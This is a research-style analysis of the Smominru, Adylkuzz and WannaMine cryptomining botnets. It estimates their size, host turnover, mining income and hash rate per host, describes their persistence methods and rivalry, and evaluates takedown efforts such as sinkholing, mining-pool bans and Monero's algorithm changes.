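Russia and Taiwan appear near the top of nearly every list of infections by country. Proofpoint found most Smominru hosts in Russia, India and Taiwan in January 2018. A year later, Mertens ranked Russia first, followed by China, Taiwan, Ukraine and India. China then led in Harpaz's and Szappanos's 2019 figures, ahead of Taiwan, Russia and Brazil. Each country on Harpaz's list had several thousand infected machines. IBM recorded uploads from 180 countries.

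Harpaz found victims at American universities, medical firms and security companies, and concluded that the attacks were untargeted. Her evidence makes it unlikely that the concentration in China, Taiwan and Russia came from a state-sponsored campaign against organisations in Asia, as IBM suggested it might. Adylkuzz also hit Avast's customers hardest in Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan, followed by Brazil and India, and Avast noted that these had been major WannaCry targets too. Three unrelated operations are unlikely to have chosen the same countries. Antiy gave a simpler explanation, that the victims were mostly in places with many connected devices and relatively weak security.

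The distribution could still change quickly. Szappanos found hardly any infected machines in China in January and February 2020, but by May the country was back in the top three. He had no explanation for the drop, but many Chinese offices were closed during part of those months because of the pandemic, so some of the missing machines may have been off. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Armenia were all in the top ten in 2020. A later Avast study, which Binary Defense summarised, found most attacks in Russia, India and Pakistan.

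### How long the average machine stayed

A botnet's size depends on how fast it gains machines and how long it keeps them. If the size is roughly steady, there is a simple relationship, known in queueing theory as Little's law:

hosts held = new hosts per day × average stay in days

Harpaz's figure of 90,000 new infections in a month is about 3,000 a day. Dividing Szappanos's figure of about 45,000 hosts by that rate gives an average of 15 days per infection. Harpaz's higher rate of 4,700 a day gives about ten days.

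This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months and methods. If Sophos, Szappanos's company, saw only half of the botnet, the true size would have been 90,000 machines, and each would have stayed in the botnet for an average of 30 days.

Szappanos's 2020 figures are a better check because both come from Sophos and cover the same year. If Sophos missed half of the machines in each count, the errors would cancel out. Of the 175,000 machines infected that year, about 40,000 were presumably already in the botnet on 1 January. That leaves 135,000 new ones over five months, or around 900 a day, and 40,000 divided by 900 gives an average stay of about 45 days. This assumes a steady botnet, though infections grew and then fell in May. If some machines were counted more than once under different addresses, there were fewer new machines and the average stay was longer.

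So the average was probably somewhere between two weeks and two months, and I would put more weight on the longer end.

The average can also hide large differences between machines. If nine out of ten hosts stayed in the botnet for five days and the tenth stayed for 105, the average would be 15 days, but the long-lasting hosts would make up 70 percent of the botnet at any moment. Most of the operators' computing power would then come from a small minority of all the machines they infected, the neglected ones.

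The same arithmetic can roughly correct Proofpoint's sinkhole count. Over four weeks, a botnet whose hosts stay 45 days on average gains new machines equal to about 62 percent of its size, so a total of 526,000 would mean about 324,000 hosts at any one time. With an average stay of 15 days, it would mean about 183,000. The estimate would be closer to the published total if the count covered less than four weeks. It would be lower if hosts changed addresses during the count, and higher if several hosts shared an address.

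Adjusting for turnover in the same way reduces IBM's count of 84,683 addresses over 11 days to between 49,000 and 68,000. That is close to Szappanos's figure for later in the year, but far below the lowest estimate for January 2018. Turnover alone therefore can't explain the gap between the 2018 and 2019 counts. Either the botnet had lost most of its machines within a year, or the later teams saw only part of it.

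## How much did they earn, and how much computing does that imply?

Smominru had mined about 8,900 XMR by the end of January 2018, worth roughly $3 million at that week's prices. The 526,000 machines that defenders had counted in the sinkhole's log were each bringing in about 1.6 cents a day on average. Between 24,000 and 88,000 ordinary PCs mining at full speed all day could have produced the same income.

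### What the mining pools paid

Proofpoint linked three payment addresses to Smominru. The oldest, in use since before May 2017, received 2,000 XMR up to September. Its successor received about 6,800 XMR by 13 January 2018, and the third had just come into use. At the end of January the botnet was mining roughly 24 XMR a day, worth $8,500. Proofpoint valued the total mined at $2.8 to $3.6 million.

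The dollar figures assume that the operators kept every coin and could sell at that week's price. If they sold as they went along, they would have earned much less, since one XMR was worth only about $27 in May 2017. The 8,900 XMR would have brought in a little over $500,000 in late 2019, when the price was around $60. Nobody outside the group knows when they sold, so the amounts in XMR are more reliable.

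By late 2019 income was much lower. Szappanos estimated that the botnet was mining nearly 5 XMR a day, or about $300. One of its addresses had accumulated 1,077 XMR by the end of July that year, worth about $83,000 at the time.

For Adylkuzz, Proofpoint found three addresses that had received just over $22,000, $7,000 and $14,000 by mid-May 2017, a total of about $43,000. At $27 per XMR, that is around 1,600 XMR. If most of it arrived in the three weeks after 24 April, Adylkuzz was earning more than 70 XMR a day. That is three times as much as Smominru earned the following January, even though Smominru probably had twice the hash rate.

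The difference comes from the rest of the Monero network. As the price rose, more people mined, so the same computing power earned a smaller share of the coins. Smominru's daily income in XMR shows a similar decline. Its second address received 6,800 XMR over roughly 105 to 135 days, depending on when in September it began, or 50 to 65 XMR a day, at least twice the rate in late January. Income alone is therefore not enough to work out how much computing power a botnet had.

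There seems to be no public earnings figure for WannaMine.

These sums are all minimums. Proofpoint expected to find many more addresses for Adylkuzz, whose operators seemed to change addresses regularly so that no single one collected too much. Smominru may also have had income that Proofpoint missed. One of its modules contained a Monero address that Szappanos traced to Photominer, an earlier campaign that the same people may have run. The address isn't on Proofpoint's list, but it appears in *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners*, a survey of malicious wallets by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. When Unit 42 checked the pools in June 2018, computers mining to that address were running at about 322,000 hashes a second, worth about $500 a day at the survey's average rate.

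Other criminals earned far more from what may have been much smaller botnets. The most profitable campaign that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found, which they named Freebuf, had mined more than 163,000 XMR, 18 times Smominru's known total. It had been running since June 2016, when there was less competition and the same computing power mined much more XMR.

### Income per host

Dividing $8,500 a day by 526,000 hosts gives 1.6 cents per host per day. For late 2019, dividing $300 a day by the 43,900 addresses in Szappanos's count gives 0.7 cents per address per day.

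Both figures are far below what a PC could earn. In early 2018, Biasini, Brumaghin and colleagues at Cisco Talos estimated that an average computer mining Monero would make about 25 cents a day. By that estimate, Smominru earned about a sixteenth of what it could have from each machine counted.

Each counted host was earning two and a half times as much Monero in late 2019 as in January 2018. The value of those earnings fell from 1.6 to 0.7 cents only because the price of Monero had dropped by more than 80 percent.

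### Mining and theft

Reports on the botnet often quote a much larger sum. In October 2021, Avast's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings! (Part 1 of 2)* reported that more than $24.7 million had passed through cryptocurrency addresses linked to the botnet. Avast took those addresses from a module that steals payments.

A cryptocurrency address is a long string of letters and digits, so people usually copy and paste it. The module checked the clipboard every 600 milliseconds. If it found text in the format of an address, it replaced that text with an address belonging to the attackers, and a victim who didn't notice sent them the money.

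Szappanos had examined this module in 2019 and concluded that its addresses were unused or had never received more than a few dollars. Avast's finding doesn't necessarily contradict him, because Avast extracted more than 1,300 addresses from newer samples, compared with the 49 Sophos had published, and counted payments for almost two more years. At least one address on the older list eventually received some money. Avast shows complaints from people connected with an Ethereum address that exactly matches one Szappanos had listed.

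Avast warns that some of the $24.7 million may have come from other campaigns and that part of it came from mining, because the stealer and some miners used the same addresses. The Record's *A malware botnet has made more than $24.7 million since 2019* goes further and attributes the vast majority to theft. That could well be right, because the total covers only Bitcoin, Ether and Dogecoin and so excludes anything paid to the shared address that Avast traces in detail, which is a Monero address.

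The bigger problem is that the $24.7 million total applies early October 2021 prices to coins that had arrived over several years. The Record lists 132 bitcoins, 2,158 ether and 44.6 million dogecoins, and its dollar values imply prices of about $50,100, $3,440 and 24 cents, which match that date. Dogecoin accounts for $10.7 million of the total, but it sold for less than a cent throughout 2019 and 2020. At half a cent each, the same coins would have been worth about $220,000. Victims may therefore have lost far less than $24.7 million when they were robbed.

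Income from swapping addresses doesn't indicate how much computing power the botnet had, because a swap takes almost no processing. But mining wasn't necessarily the most profitable use of the machines. In late 2019, one diverted payment of $300 would have matched a day's mining by the whole botnet. Criminals still use the method. Microsoft's *Crypto clipper uses Tor worm-like propagation for persistence control* (2026) describes a newer program that swaps addresses, spreads like a worm and can run other code for its operators.

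### From coins to computing power

A miner's share of the network's hash rate equals, on average, its share of the new coins. For Smominru in late January 2018, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find how many coins the network issued each day. Under Monero's rules at the time, each block paid 1/524,288 of the coins still to come from a planned 18.4 million, so the reward shrank gradually. Starting from 7.58 XMR in mid-May 2017, this gives about 5.35 XMR per block by late January, or 3,850 XMR a day.
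2. Divide the botnet's 24 XMR by 3,850. Smominru was earning about 0.62 percent of all new Monero.
3. Multiply by the network's hash rate. Biasini and colleagues used an online calculator to work out that 350,000 hashes a second would earn 2.24 XMR a day. This implies a network total of about 600 million hashes a second, of which Smominru's share was 3.7 million.
4. Divide by 526,000 hosts. The result is about 7 hashes a second for each one.

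As a check on the first step, the same schedule implies a total of 16.1 million XMR in existence by June 2018, and iTnews' *Malware groups mine five percent of all Monero* gave 15.96 million in the middle of that year.

The network's hash rate is less certain. *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (2018) lists Monero's difficulty, the average number of attempts needed to win a block, as 57.4 billion on 17 April 2018. With one block every 120 seconds, the network was computing 478 million hashes a second. Using this figure lowers Smominru's output to 3.0 million hashes a second, or 5.7 per host. The January figure is the better input because Monero changed its algorithm 11 days before the April reading, cutting off miners that hadn't updated.

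The figure of 24 XMR a day is also somewhat uncertain, because Proofpoint doesn't make clear whether it measured this before or after the mining pool banned Smominru's address in January. After the ban, the operators recovered only about two thirds of their hash rate at a new address. If the figure dates from then, the intact botnet would have mined about 36 XMR a day, which implies 5.6 million hashes a second in total and nearly 11 per host.

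The estimate is about 6 to 11 hashes a second per machine, which is very little even for an old PC. Biasini and colleagues assumed 125 for a typical computer. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) assumed 80 for an average processor running a miner in a web browser, and *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* measured an average of 64 among visitors to a website. A miner installed on the machine would normally be faster than one in a browser.

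Old processors were limited by the size of their cache, the small, fast memory built into the chip, as well as by their speed. According to *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018), each parallel copy of the mining calculation needed about 2 MB of memory, which fits in the cache. A PC with 4 MB of cache could therefore run about two copies at full speed, and using more cores would have added little. For an old machine with two to four cores, 100 hashes a second is a reasonable middle value.

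Dividing the botnet's total output by the speed of one such machine gives the number of full-time equivalent hosts, meaning hosts that mine at full capacity all day.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru's income, XMR a day | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Network hash rate, million a second | 478 | 600 | 600 |
| Smominru's hash rate, million a second | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Hashes a second per counted host | 5.7 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
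| Assumed speed of one full-time host | 125 | 100 | 64 |
| Full-time equivalent hosts | 24,000 | 37,000 | 88,000 |
| Share of the 526,000 | 5% | 7% | 17% |

The number of machines could be below this range if Proofpoint was right that most hosts were servers. At 300 hashes a second each, about 12,500 machines would have been enough.

If Adylkuzz had half of Smominru's hash rate, it would have had around 19,000 full-time hosts under the middle assumptions. This estimate is weaker because Proofpoint compared the two botnets without publishing the figures.

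Even so, Smominru was a noticeable part of the Monero network. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) estimated that Coinhive, the best-known service for mining in website visitors' browsers, had about 1.18 percent of the network's hash rate in 2018. Smominru, run by one criminal group, had roughly half as much.

### Checking the method on other botnets

Seven hashes a second is so low that the method might be wrong. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study lets us test the method on botnets that a mining pool had measured directly.

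The two researchers reported Freebuf's wallets to the largest pools, and in October 2018 one pool banned two of the wallets. Its operator also told the researchers how many IP addresses had mined for each. One wallet had earned 363 XMR from 5,352 addresses, and the other 1,284 XMR from 8,099.

Converting those earnings into a hash rate requires knowing how long the wallets had been active. The study doesn't give a period, but six months is a fair guess because Freebuf moved all its mining to this pool after the algorithm change in April 2018. The network was issuing about 3,100 XMR a day in that period. At April's network hash rate, the two wallets' earnings imply roughly 60 and 140 hashes a second per address. If the wallets had been mining for a year, these figures would be about half as high, but still several times Smominru's.

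A second campaign in the study, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil called USA-138, allows a simpler check that doesn't require estimating the network's hash rate or the length of the campaign. They found that more than 13,000 IP addresses had been mining for its most active wallet. Unit 42's survey recorded the same wallet mining at 1.25 million hashes a second in June 2018. That is about 96 hashes a second for each address.

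PCs that share an IP address make the output per machine look too high. But the pool's list built up over time, while Unit 42 measured the hash rate at a single moment, which makes the output per machine look too low. For all three wallets, the result is close to what an ordinary PC should achieve.

Smominru's output per host was around a tenth of theirs, most likely because the counts covered different things. A pool's list contains only machines that connected to mine, while Proofpoint's sinkhole also logged infected machines without a working miner. Most of the 526,000 hosts were probably not mining at any given moment, and the ones that were may have been running at fairly normal speed.

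### Why most hosts produced so little

Turnover explains part of the gap. Allowing for machines that left during the count, Smominru probably held between 183,000 and 324,000 hosts at once. With a total of 3.7 million hashes a second, each host would have averaged 12 to 20 hashes a second, which is more than seven but still only an eighth to a fifth of what an old PC could do.

Many of the remaining machines would have been switched off for part of the day. Unit 42 found that the hash rates of several malicious wallets rose and fell once every 24 hours. It suggested people were turning off their computers in the evening, or the malware mined only at certain times or when nobody was using the machine. Other wallets had a steady output, as you would expect from servers.

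Operators could also mine more slowly to avoid being noticed. The free mining programs they used could limit the processor load, the temperature or the number of cores, and could pause at intervals, as Biasini and colleagues describe. The Adylkuzz miner that Proofpoint recorded was set to use a single thread, which would have left most of a four-core processor free. But this recording came from one infected test machine, and the operators may have used other settings elsewhere.

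The miner never worked on some hosts. One version used by Smominru needed four extra files, which the malware had to download separately. In a log from September 2019 that Szappanos published, several downloads failed, including one of a program that the malware was supposed to start. That machine was infected and would have contacted the botnet's servers, but it may have been earning nothing at that point. The version that quit on computers with only one processor would also have left those machines infected but earning nothing.

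Outdated miners could also explain low output, but only in later counts. After Monero changed its algorithm, an old miner kept the victim's processor busy without producing valid work. The first such change that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil tracked was in April 2018, so it can't explain the low output in January.

No single cause has to be very large. If half of the 526,000 hosts were in the botnet at any one time, half of those were switched on, half of those had a working miner, and the miners ran at half speed, the botnet would be equivalent to about 33,000 full-time machines, close to the middle estimate. These fractions are illustrative, because nobody has measured them separately for Smominru.

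The figures for late 2019 also suggest that the 2018 count included many unproductive machines. By then Monero was issuing only about 1,500 XMR a day, so Smominru's 5 XMR was 0.33 percent of the total. The botnet had half its former share of the network with a twelfth of the counted hosts, so its share per host was about six times as large. Sophos could have missed part of the botnet, and the algorithm that Monero adopted in November 2019 suited ordinary processors better than the old one, which may explain some of the difference. But a sixfold difference is easier to explain if many of the 526,000 hosts counted in 2018 had contributed little or nothing.

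The reason for the low output affects how much other software could have done with the same machines. An operator can remove a limit on processor use in minutes, at the risk that more owners will notice, but can't use a PC during the 14 hours a day it is switched off, or after someone has cleaned it. The results from Freebuf and USA-138 suggest that missing and idle machines caused most of the shortfall. If so, Smominru's operators could not have raised their output much by changing the settings.

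## How did they stay on a machine once inside?

Smominru and WannaMine left instructions in several places on each host, and almost any one of them could restart the malware or download a fresh copy. So an owner who deleted the miner might have it back within a few hours.

Security researchers call any such arrangement persistence. It has to withstand reboots, file scans and partial clean-ups. A reboot clears the computer's memory and ends every program that nothing starts again. A file scan, the traditional job of antivirus software, searches the disk for malicious files. In a partial clean-up, someone removes what they can find and misses the rest. The miners' hiding places coped with these in different ways:

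| Hiding place | After a reboot | In a file scan | If someone deletes only the miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service or scheduled task | Windows starts it again | The scan may find the program but miss the entry that starts it | Can run or download the miner again |
| Added administrator account | Still there | There is no file to find | Lets the attackers log in again |
| Job inside a database server | Runs again on schedule | Sits among the database's own data | Can download the miner again |
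| WMI subscription | Runs again on schedule | Sits in a Windows system database | Can run or download the miner again |
| Bootkit | Runs before Windows does | Can show the scanner a clean copy of the disk | Can download everything again |

### Services, tasks, accounts and database jobs

SonicWall found that Adylkuzz added a Windows service, a background program that usually starts with the computer, so that it would survive a reboot. On a test machine, Proofpoint also recorded Adylkuzz marking one of its files as hidden and adding a firewall rule named after the Chrome browser.

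Smominru made more use of scheduled tasks, which Windows runs at a set time or after a set event. Its main installation script typically created five, according to Szappanos. Three downloaded a program from the attackers' servers each time the computer started, and the other two ran files already on the computer. An entry in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, also downloaded the malware at startup. The three tasks and the registry entry contained only download instructions, so if a scanner deleted every malicious program on the disk, the computer would download them all again the next time it started.

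WannaMine 4.0 also used a service, but made it harder to search for. Version 3.0 gave its service a fixed name, so defenders who knew the name could search for it across a network. Version 4.0 named the service and its program file by randomly combining words from a built-in list, according to CrowdStrike, and one result sounded like a Microsoft networking component. The malware also falsified the file's date. On a Windows 7 machine, the file appeared to be from 2009, although it had been compiled in 2019. Its digital fingerprint was not in VirusTotal, a large public collection of scanned files, so a search for known fingerprints would have missed it too.

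The disguise covered only part of the malware, because version 4.0 still kept its copy of EternalBlue in a folder with a fixed name and gave the miner a fixed filename. Removing the malware meant stopping the malicious process, deleting the service and deleting the leftover files. On Windows 7, the malware shared a process with genuine Windows services, so killing that process could have made the computer unstable.

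The administrator account that Smominru created on each host let the attackers log in later if they could still reach the host, but it did nothing by itself. An antivirus program is unlikely to flag an account, since many legitimate programs and people create them.

On database servers, the attackers could also use Microsoft SQL Server's own scheduler, which administrators use for routine work such as backups. Harpaz found that Smominru's operators used it to run jobs after a reboot or every 30 minutes. These jobs would not have appeared in the Windows task list.

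### Windows Management Instrumentation

Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) can run a program automatically when something happens on the computer. An administrator sets this up by creating a subscription, which has three parts, according to Trend Micro's *Miner Uses WMI and EternalBlue To Spread Filelessly*: a filter that states the condition, a consumer that contains the action, and a binding that connects the two. Windows stores all three in WMI's database. In the Smominru infections that Trend Micro examined in 2017, the condition was a timer that went off every three hours, and the action was a script that got download instructions from a command server.

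WannaMine kept the malware itself in the WMI database. CrowdStrike found an entry whose name resembled a genuine Windows component's. It contained the miner, the password-stealing program Mimikatz, the code for spreading to other computers, and two Microsoft library files in case the host lacked them. Every 90 minutes, a WMI subscription triggered a command that loaded the code it needed from the database and ran it in memory.

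A reboot stopped the miner only until the timer next went off. A file scan had no separate miner file to find, because the malware was stored as encoded text among legitimate system data. If someone deleted the subscription, a daily scheduled task that checked for it downloaded the malware again.

In *WannaMine analysis study*, Rodríguez Fernández (2021) examined a later WannaMine sample for Spain's national cybersecurity institute, which had detected it in the systems of at least one national body. This version had two subscriptions, one that ran about every 3 hours and 45 minutes and another that ran four to five minutes after the computer started. He called the attack only partially fileless because it wrote a driver to disk to make mining faster. If the miner in memory failed to start properly, the malware also wrote a second miner to disk.

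The driver was legitimate, but it had a known flaw that a program already on the computer could use to gain full control. Although WannaMine did not exploit this flaw, the driver could leave the computer more vulnerable to other malware, even after someone removed the miner.

Rodríguez Fernández published a clean-up script that deletes the parts of both subscriptions, the stored malware, the driver, several other files and a scheduled task. But the script checks for the second miner under a slightly different filename from the one in his analysis, so as printed it would probably leave that file behind. Nothing should start the file once the subscriptions are gone, but a similar mistake with a subscription could have undone the whole clean-up.

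He dated his sample to the end of 2019, the same year as the version 4.0 file, so the two designs were in use at about the same time and the versions do not form a single line of development. The second miner also paid a different address from the first, which he thought might mean another attacker was reusing the malware.

### Code that runs before Windows

When an older-style PC starts, it runs a small piece of code from the beginning of its disk to load Windows. A bootkit is malware that inserts itself at this stage, before any antivirus program is running. Smominru's earliest known bootkit installer dates from June 2018, and the botnet began using bootkits heavily in early 2019.

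The security company Zscaler described one version that moved the original startup code to the next section of the disk and put its own code first. After running, the malware passed control to the original code, so Windows seemed to start normally. It also altered the part of Windows that reads and writes the disk. It could then show a clean copy to any program that inspected the infected area and turn attempts to overwrite that area into reads, so repairs had no effect.

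The bootkit also stopped the processes of many antivirus products and prevented one Chinese product's drivers from loading by claiming names they needed. Even if someone removed every other part of Smominru from Windows, the bootkit could download the malware again after the next restart.

It skipped disks with the GPT layout, which most PCs built for Windows 8 or later use. The part that restarted the rest of the malware also shut itself down in safe mode, a minimal way of starting Windows for repairs. The GPT restriction probably made little difference to the operators, because more than 70 percent of the infected hosts in Szappanos's data ran Windows 7.

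### How one surviving part restored the rest

Smominru's components had overlapping functions. Several ran a similar update procedure, and Szappanos concluded that the few components left after a partial clean-up could restore the malware to full strength.

Suppose an administrator deleted the miner, the Trojan, the bootkit and all five scheduled tasks but overlooked the WMI subscription. Within three hours it would download a list of programs, typically including the bootkit installer and the package containing the main installation script. The script would create the tasks again, and at the next startup the tasks would download the Trojan and the miner. (Some versions of the script did not set up a WMI subscription, but they still had the other methods.)

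This redundancy means that a small oversight can leave a machine infected. If an administrator has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of eight persistence mechanisms, the chance of finding all eight is 43 percent.

Trend Micro's *Uncovering a MyKings Variant Via MDR* describes an infection at an electronics company in the Asia-Pacific region. In May 2019, investigators found scheduled tasks, WMI objects, a bootkit and registry entries that the malware had added in 2017, so it had apparently been there for about two years. The network monitor showed a backdoor, a miner and a Trojan, which someone unfamiliar with the botnet might have taken for attacks by several groups. Trend Micro warned that deleting the visible mechanisms would not completely remove the infection.

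The operators had more than 20 servers, most of them in the United States, and kept many files on several at once for similar redundancy. The bootkit could also download an updated list of server addresses, which had six entries when Szappanos published it.

Central control made Smominru easy to change. In mid-October 2019 its operators switched from one version of the bootkit installer to another almost instantly by replacing files on the download servers. But a Smominru host that had lost some of its components could restore them only if at least one of the server addresses it had still worked. WannaMine's WMI method could restart the miner on an infected host without a server, because everything required was already in the WMI database. The method needed a server only to infect new hosts or to replace a missing subscription.

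### Removing rivals and closing the way in

Two miners running at full speed on the same host would each get roughly half of the processor's time. Smominru's installation script therefore stopped about 50 kinds of process by name and deleted their programs. Most seem to have belonged to other miners or to older versions of Smominru. One of the names was also the filename SonicWall had recorded for Adylkuzz, so the two botnets may have competed for some of the same hosts.

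Removing old versions made sense because mining pools had already blocked some of the payment addresses those versions used. A miner using a blocked address would have taken up the processor without earning anything.

The operators also removed rivals' ways of coming back. They deleted other groups' scheduled tasks and database jobs, and either deleted the accounts those groups had added or changed the passwords on them. The bootkit checked for other bootkits and tried to restore the original startup code before installing itself. WannaMine deleted WMI subscriptions whose names did not resemble its own.

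None of this would have helped for long if rivals could break in again, so Adylkuzz and Smominru both set firewall rules that blocked incoming SMB connections. Smominru blocked several related services too. The host could still attack other computers, but nobody could use EternalBlue against it from outside. Szappanos found a very early version of Smominru's script, from June 2017, that did almost nothing except set such rules, and he remarks that it left the computer cleaner than before, apart from Smominru itself.

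The firewall rules protected the operators' control of the host but didn't repair the flaw in Windows. An owner who removed the malware and the rules without installing the patch would have exposed the host again. Smominru's rules left the SQL Server port open, so other attackers could still try to guess a weak database password. The operators may have left it open because closing it would have cut off the database's users and alerted an administrator.

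Blocking SMB could attract attention too, because it stopped the host from sharing files. Proofpoint and CCIRC both listed the loss of shared Windows resources as a symptom of Adylkuzz. Few people would have noticed this on a home PC, but it would have stopped an office file server from doing its main job.

### Did Adylkuzz slow WannaCry down?

Proofpoint suggested in May 2017 that Adylkuzz "may have in fact limited" WannaCry's spread. Others made the claim sound firmer. SC Magazine reported that Adylkuzz could have helped shut down the ransomware attack, and the security company Bitdefender wrote that the botnet was reducing WannaCry infections.

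The reasoning is sound for an individual host, since Adylkuzz started spreading 10 to 18 days before WannaCry and blocked the service that WannaCry attacked. Whether this changed the whole outbreak depends on how many vulnerable hosts Adylkuzz had already infected, and nobody has a reliable count.

In a statement published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, Symantec said it had blocked more than 44 million attempts to exploit the Windows flaw but had seen fewer than 200 machines infected with Adylkuzz. This is only weak evidence that the botnet was small, because Symantec attributed the low number to its software, which stopped the attacks before they could install anything. Computers without such protection may have been infected much more often.

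Adylkuzz probably protected some computers from WannaCry, but Marcus Hutchins's domain did far more to end the outbreak. Even a large Adylkuzz botnet would probably have had a modest effect. The rough estimate of 263,000 Adylkuzz hosts is only about a tenth of the 2 to 3 million systems that Kryptos Logic believed WannaCry reached after the domain had disarmed it. The effect could have been larger than that share suggests, because Adylkuzz took hosts exposed to the internet, which WannaCry could have used to reach the office networks behind them. But WannaCry needed only one other exposed host to get into the same network.

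### Work that owners can notice

A miner has to use the processor, even if it hides its files well. In January 2018 CrowdStrike reported that the heavy load from mining had crashed systems and applications, leaving some companies unable to operate for days or even weeks. But Avast thought most people with Adylkuzz would notice only a slightly slower computer, and Symantec thought they were unlikely to notice it at all.

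The three companies probably saw different victims. Businesses call in a company like CrowdStrike when something has gone badly wrong, so CrowdStrike's cases include few miners that caused no trouble. The malware's settings also mattered. Few owners would notice a miner limited to one thread, like the one on Proofpoint's test machine. But a miner that uses every core can cripple a busy server, though it may cause little trouble on an idle PC.

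Mining more slowly makes discovery less likely but reduces income. If a miner running at full speed lasts two weeks before someone removes it, one running at a quarter of that speed has to last eight weeks to earn the same amount. Smominru's operators recorded the processor load on each victim's machine, which gave them some of the information they needed to choose a speed. Harpaz does not report whether they used it.

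Network traffic can reveal more about an infection than a slow computer does, because even a miner hidden in the WMI database has to send its work to a pool. In 2023 Darktrace was monitoring the network of a customer in education when a database server began contacting what were probably Smominru's command servers. *How Darktrace Triumphed Over MyKings Botnet* (Aturaka, 2023) dates the first contact to 6 March. On 29 April the server downloaded a script for disabling parts of Windows' built-in antivirus, and Darktrace first detected mining on 27 May, 82 days after the first contact. Until then the server may have mined nothing and given its owner no heavy load to notice.

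## How long did removal take, and what worked?

Most machines left Smominru within weeks or months, but the botnet lasted about seven years because its operators kept finding new hosts. Several attempts to stop the miners left many machines still open to EternalBlue, and in 2021, four years after Microsoft's patch, there were enough of them to support another mining campaign. Defenders could often reduce the operators' income, but they rarely cleaned many hosts at once. The largest clean-up removed a different mining worm, Retadup, after French police took over its command server.

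### One machine

An average Smominru infection probably lasted between two weeks and two months, but Harpaz found that the worm had reinfected a quarter of its victims. She concluded that their owners had removed the malware without fixing the flaw or weak password that had let it in. If each reinfection lasted about as long as the first infection, reinfection added at least a quarter to the average victim's total time in the botnet.

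Some of these machines may never have been clean between infections. Smominru left the SQL Server port open on its hosts, so an attacker who guessed the database password could have infected a host that already had the malware. Harpaz does not describe how she distinguished these hosts from ones that were cleaned and then reinfected.

Reinfection could be very fast. In 2017, a Proofpoint lab machine joined Adylkuzz within 20 minutes of being exposed. Inside an office, the attack could also come from a neighbouring PC. Suppose a company has 60 infected PCs and cleans ten a day without patching them. The other 50 can attack those ten overnight. The company has to patch each machine before reconnecting it, or take the whole group off the network.

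Harpaz acknowledged that patching is often complicated in large data centres, so she also recommended dividing up the network and exposing fewer servers to the internet. Her team contacted the victims it could identify and published a free detection script, but there seem to be no figures on how many owners then cleaned their machines.

Other owners didn't notice anything for years. The electronics company infected in 2017 found out in May 2019 because it was setting up Trend Micro's monitoring service. By then it was hard to tell what the malware had done, because many of the botnet's download addresses worked only briefly. A host that stays infected for two years gives the operators as much machine time as almost 50 hosts that stay infected for 15 days each.

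### The action against Smominru in January 2018

Proofpoint and its partners tried to disrupt the whole botnet while they were counting it. The order of events was roughly this:

1. Proofpoint, abuse.ch and the Shadowserver Foundation redirected some of the botnet's traffic to a sinkhole.
2. Proofpoint asked MineXMR, the mining pool that Smominru was using, to ban its payment address.
3. The pool did so several days after the operation began. The operators stopped using the address around 13 January.
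4. The operators registered new domains and began mining to a new address at the same pool.
5. The botnet's hash rate returned to about two thirds of its earlier level.

The operators seem to have reacted within a day or two. Proofpoint lists the new payment address as in use after 14 January. Two command domains on its list contain the digits 0115 and 0116, which look like dates. It also lists miner files numbered 0114, 0121 and 0126. If those are dates too, the group was releasing new versions of its miner throughout the second half of the month.

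A ban on its own is easy to get around, because the operator can create a new Monero address for free and tell the hosts to use it. The sinkhole probably made that harder. If a host's malware contained only domains that the defenders controlled, it could not receive the new address and may have kept mining to the banned one. Proofpoint thought the group might have lost control of a third of the botnet. The other hosts could presumably still reach a working domain.

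At that week's prices, the missing third was worth between $2,800 and $4,250 a day, depending on whether Proofpoint's figure of 24 XMR a day dates from before or after the ban. The operation continued despite the loss. Patrick Wheeler of Proofpoint told Threatpost that the botnet's resilience was one of the things that made it unique.

The lost hosts were still infected, since a sinkhole of this kind only receives their traffic. But the operators may have had trouble recapturing them. Where Smominru's own firewall rules blocked incoming SMB connections, the operators would have been unable to use EternalBlue again.

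Hosting companies could have done more. SharkTech never replied to Proofpoint about the command servers. In 2019 Harpaz's team reported a newer set of servers to their providers. Again nobody replied, but some of the servers then stopped offering malicious files. Many of the attacks came from the networks of large Western companies, among which Harpaz named Verizon and Rackspace. She thought a large fraction of the attacks would have stopped if such companies had blocked malicious traffic leaving their networks, as many others already did.

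### Banning addresses and changing the algorithm

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had similar results when they reported other campaigns to mining pools. After MineXMR banned two of Freebuf's addresses in October 2018, the operator moved to a pool the campaign had used before. Freebuf's income fell considerably, but Monero also changed its algorithm that month, so the ban was only part of the reason. The operators of USA-138 also switched pools after a ban and were still receiving payments after the algorithm change.

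The two researchers concluded that reporting addresses to pools was not an effective countermeasure. Some pools refused to ban anyone. MineXMR cooperated, but it blocked only addresses with many connections, so a botnet could escape by mining through a proxy. About half of the campaigns used more than one pool. On criminal forums, users advised each other to keep a botnet below 2,000 machines or put it behind a proxy. The operators of Indexsinas, the mining worm that Guardicore tracked, used a private pool, so defenders had no public pool to complain to.

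Monero's developers had a much larger effect without aiming at botnets. They changed the mining algorithm on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019. Each time, honest miners only had to install an update, while a criminal had to update every infected host or that host's work no longer counted.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported that, of 2,235 campaigns, about 72 percent had stopped after the first change, 89 percent after the second and 96 percent after the third. The table gives the share still active after each date, grouped by the total Monero each campaign had mined.

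| Total mined | Campaigns | Active after April 2018 | Active after October 2018 | Active after March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 XMR | 2,013 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 154 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 53 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 10,000 XMR | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| All | 2,235 | 27.6% | 10.7% | 3.5% |

That leaves about 617 campaigns after the first change, 239 after the second and 78 after the third. About 61 percent of the remaining campaigns ended at the second change, and about 67 percent of those still left ended at the third.

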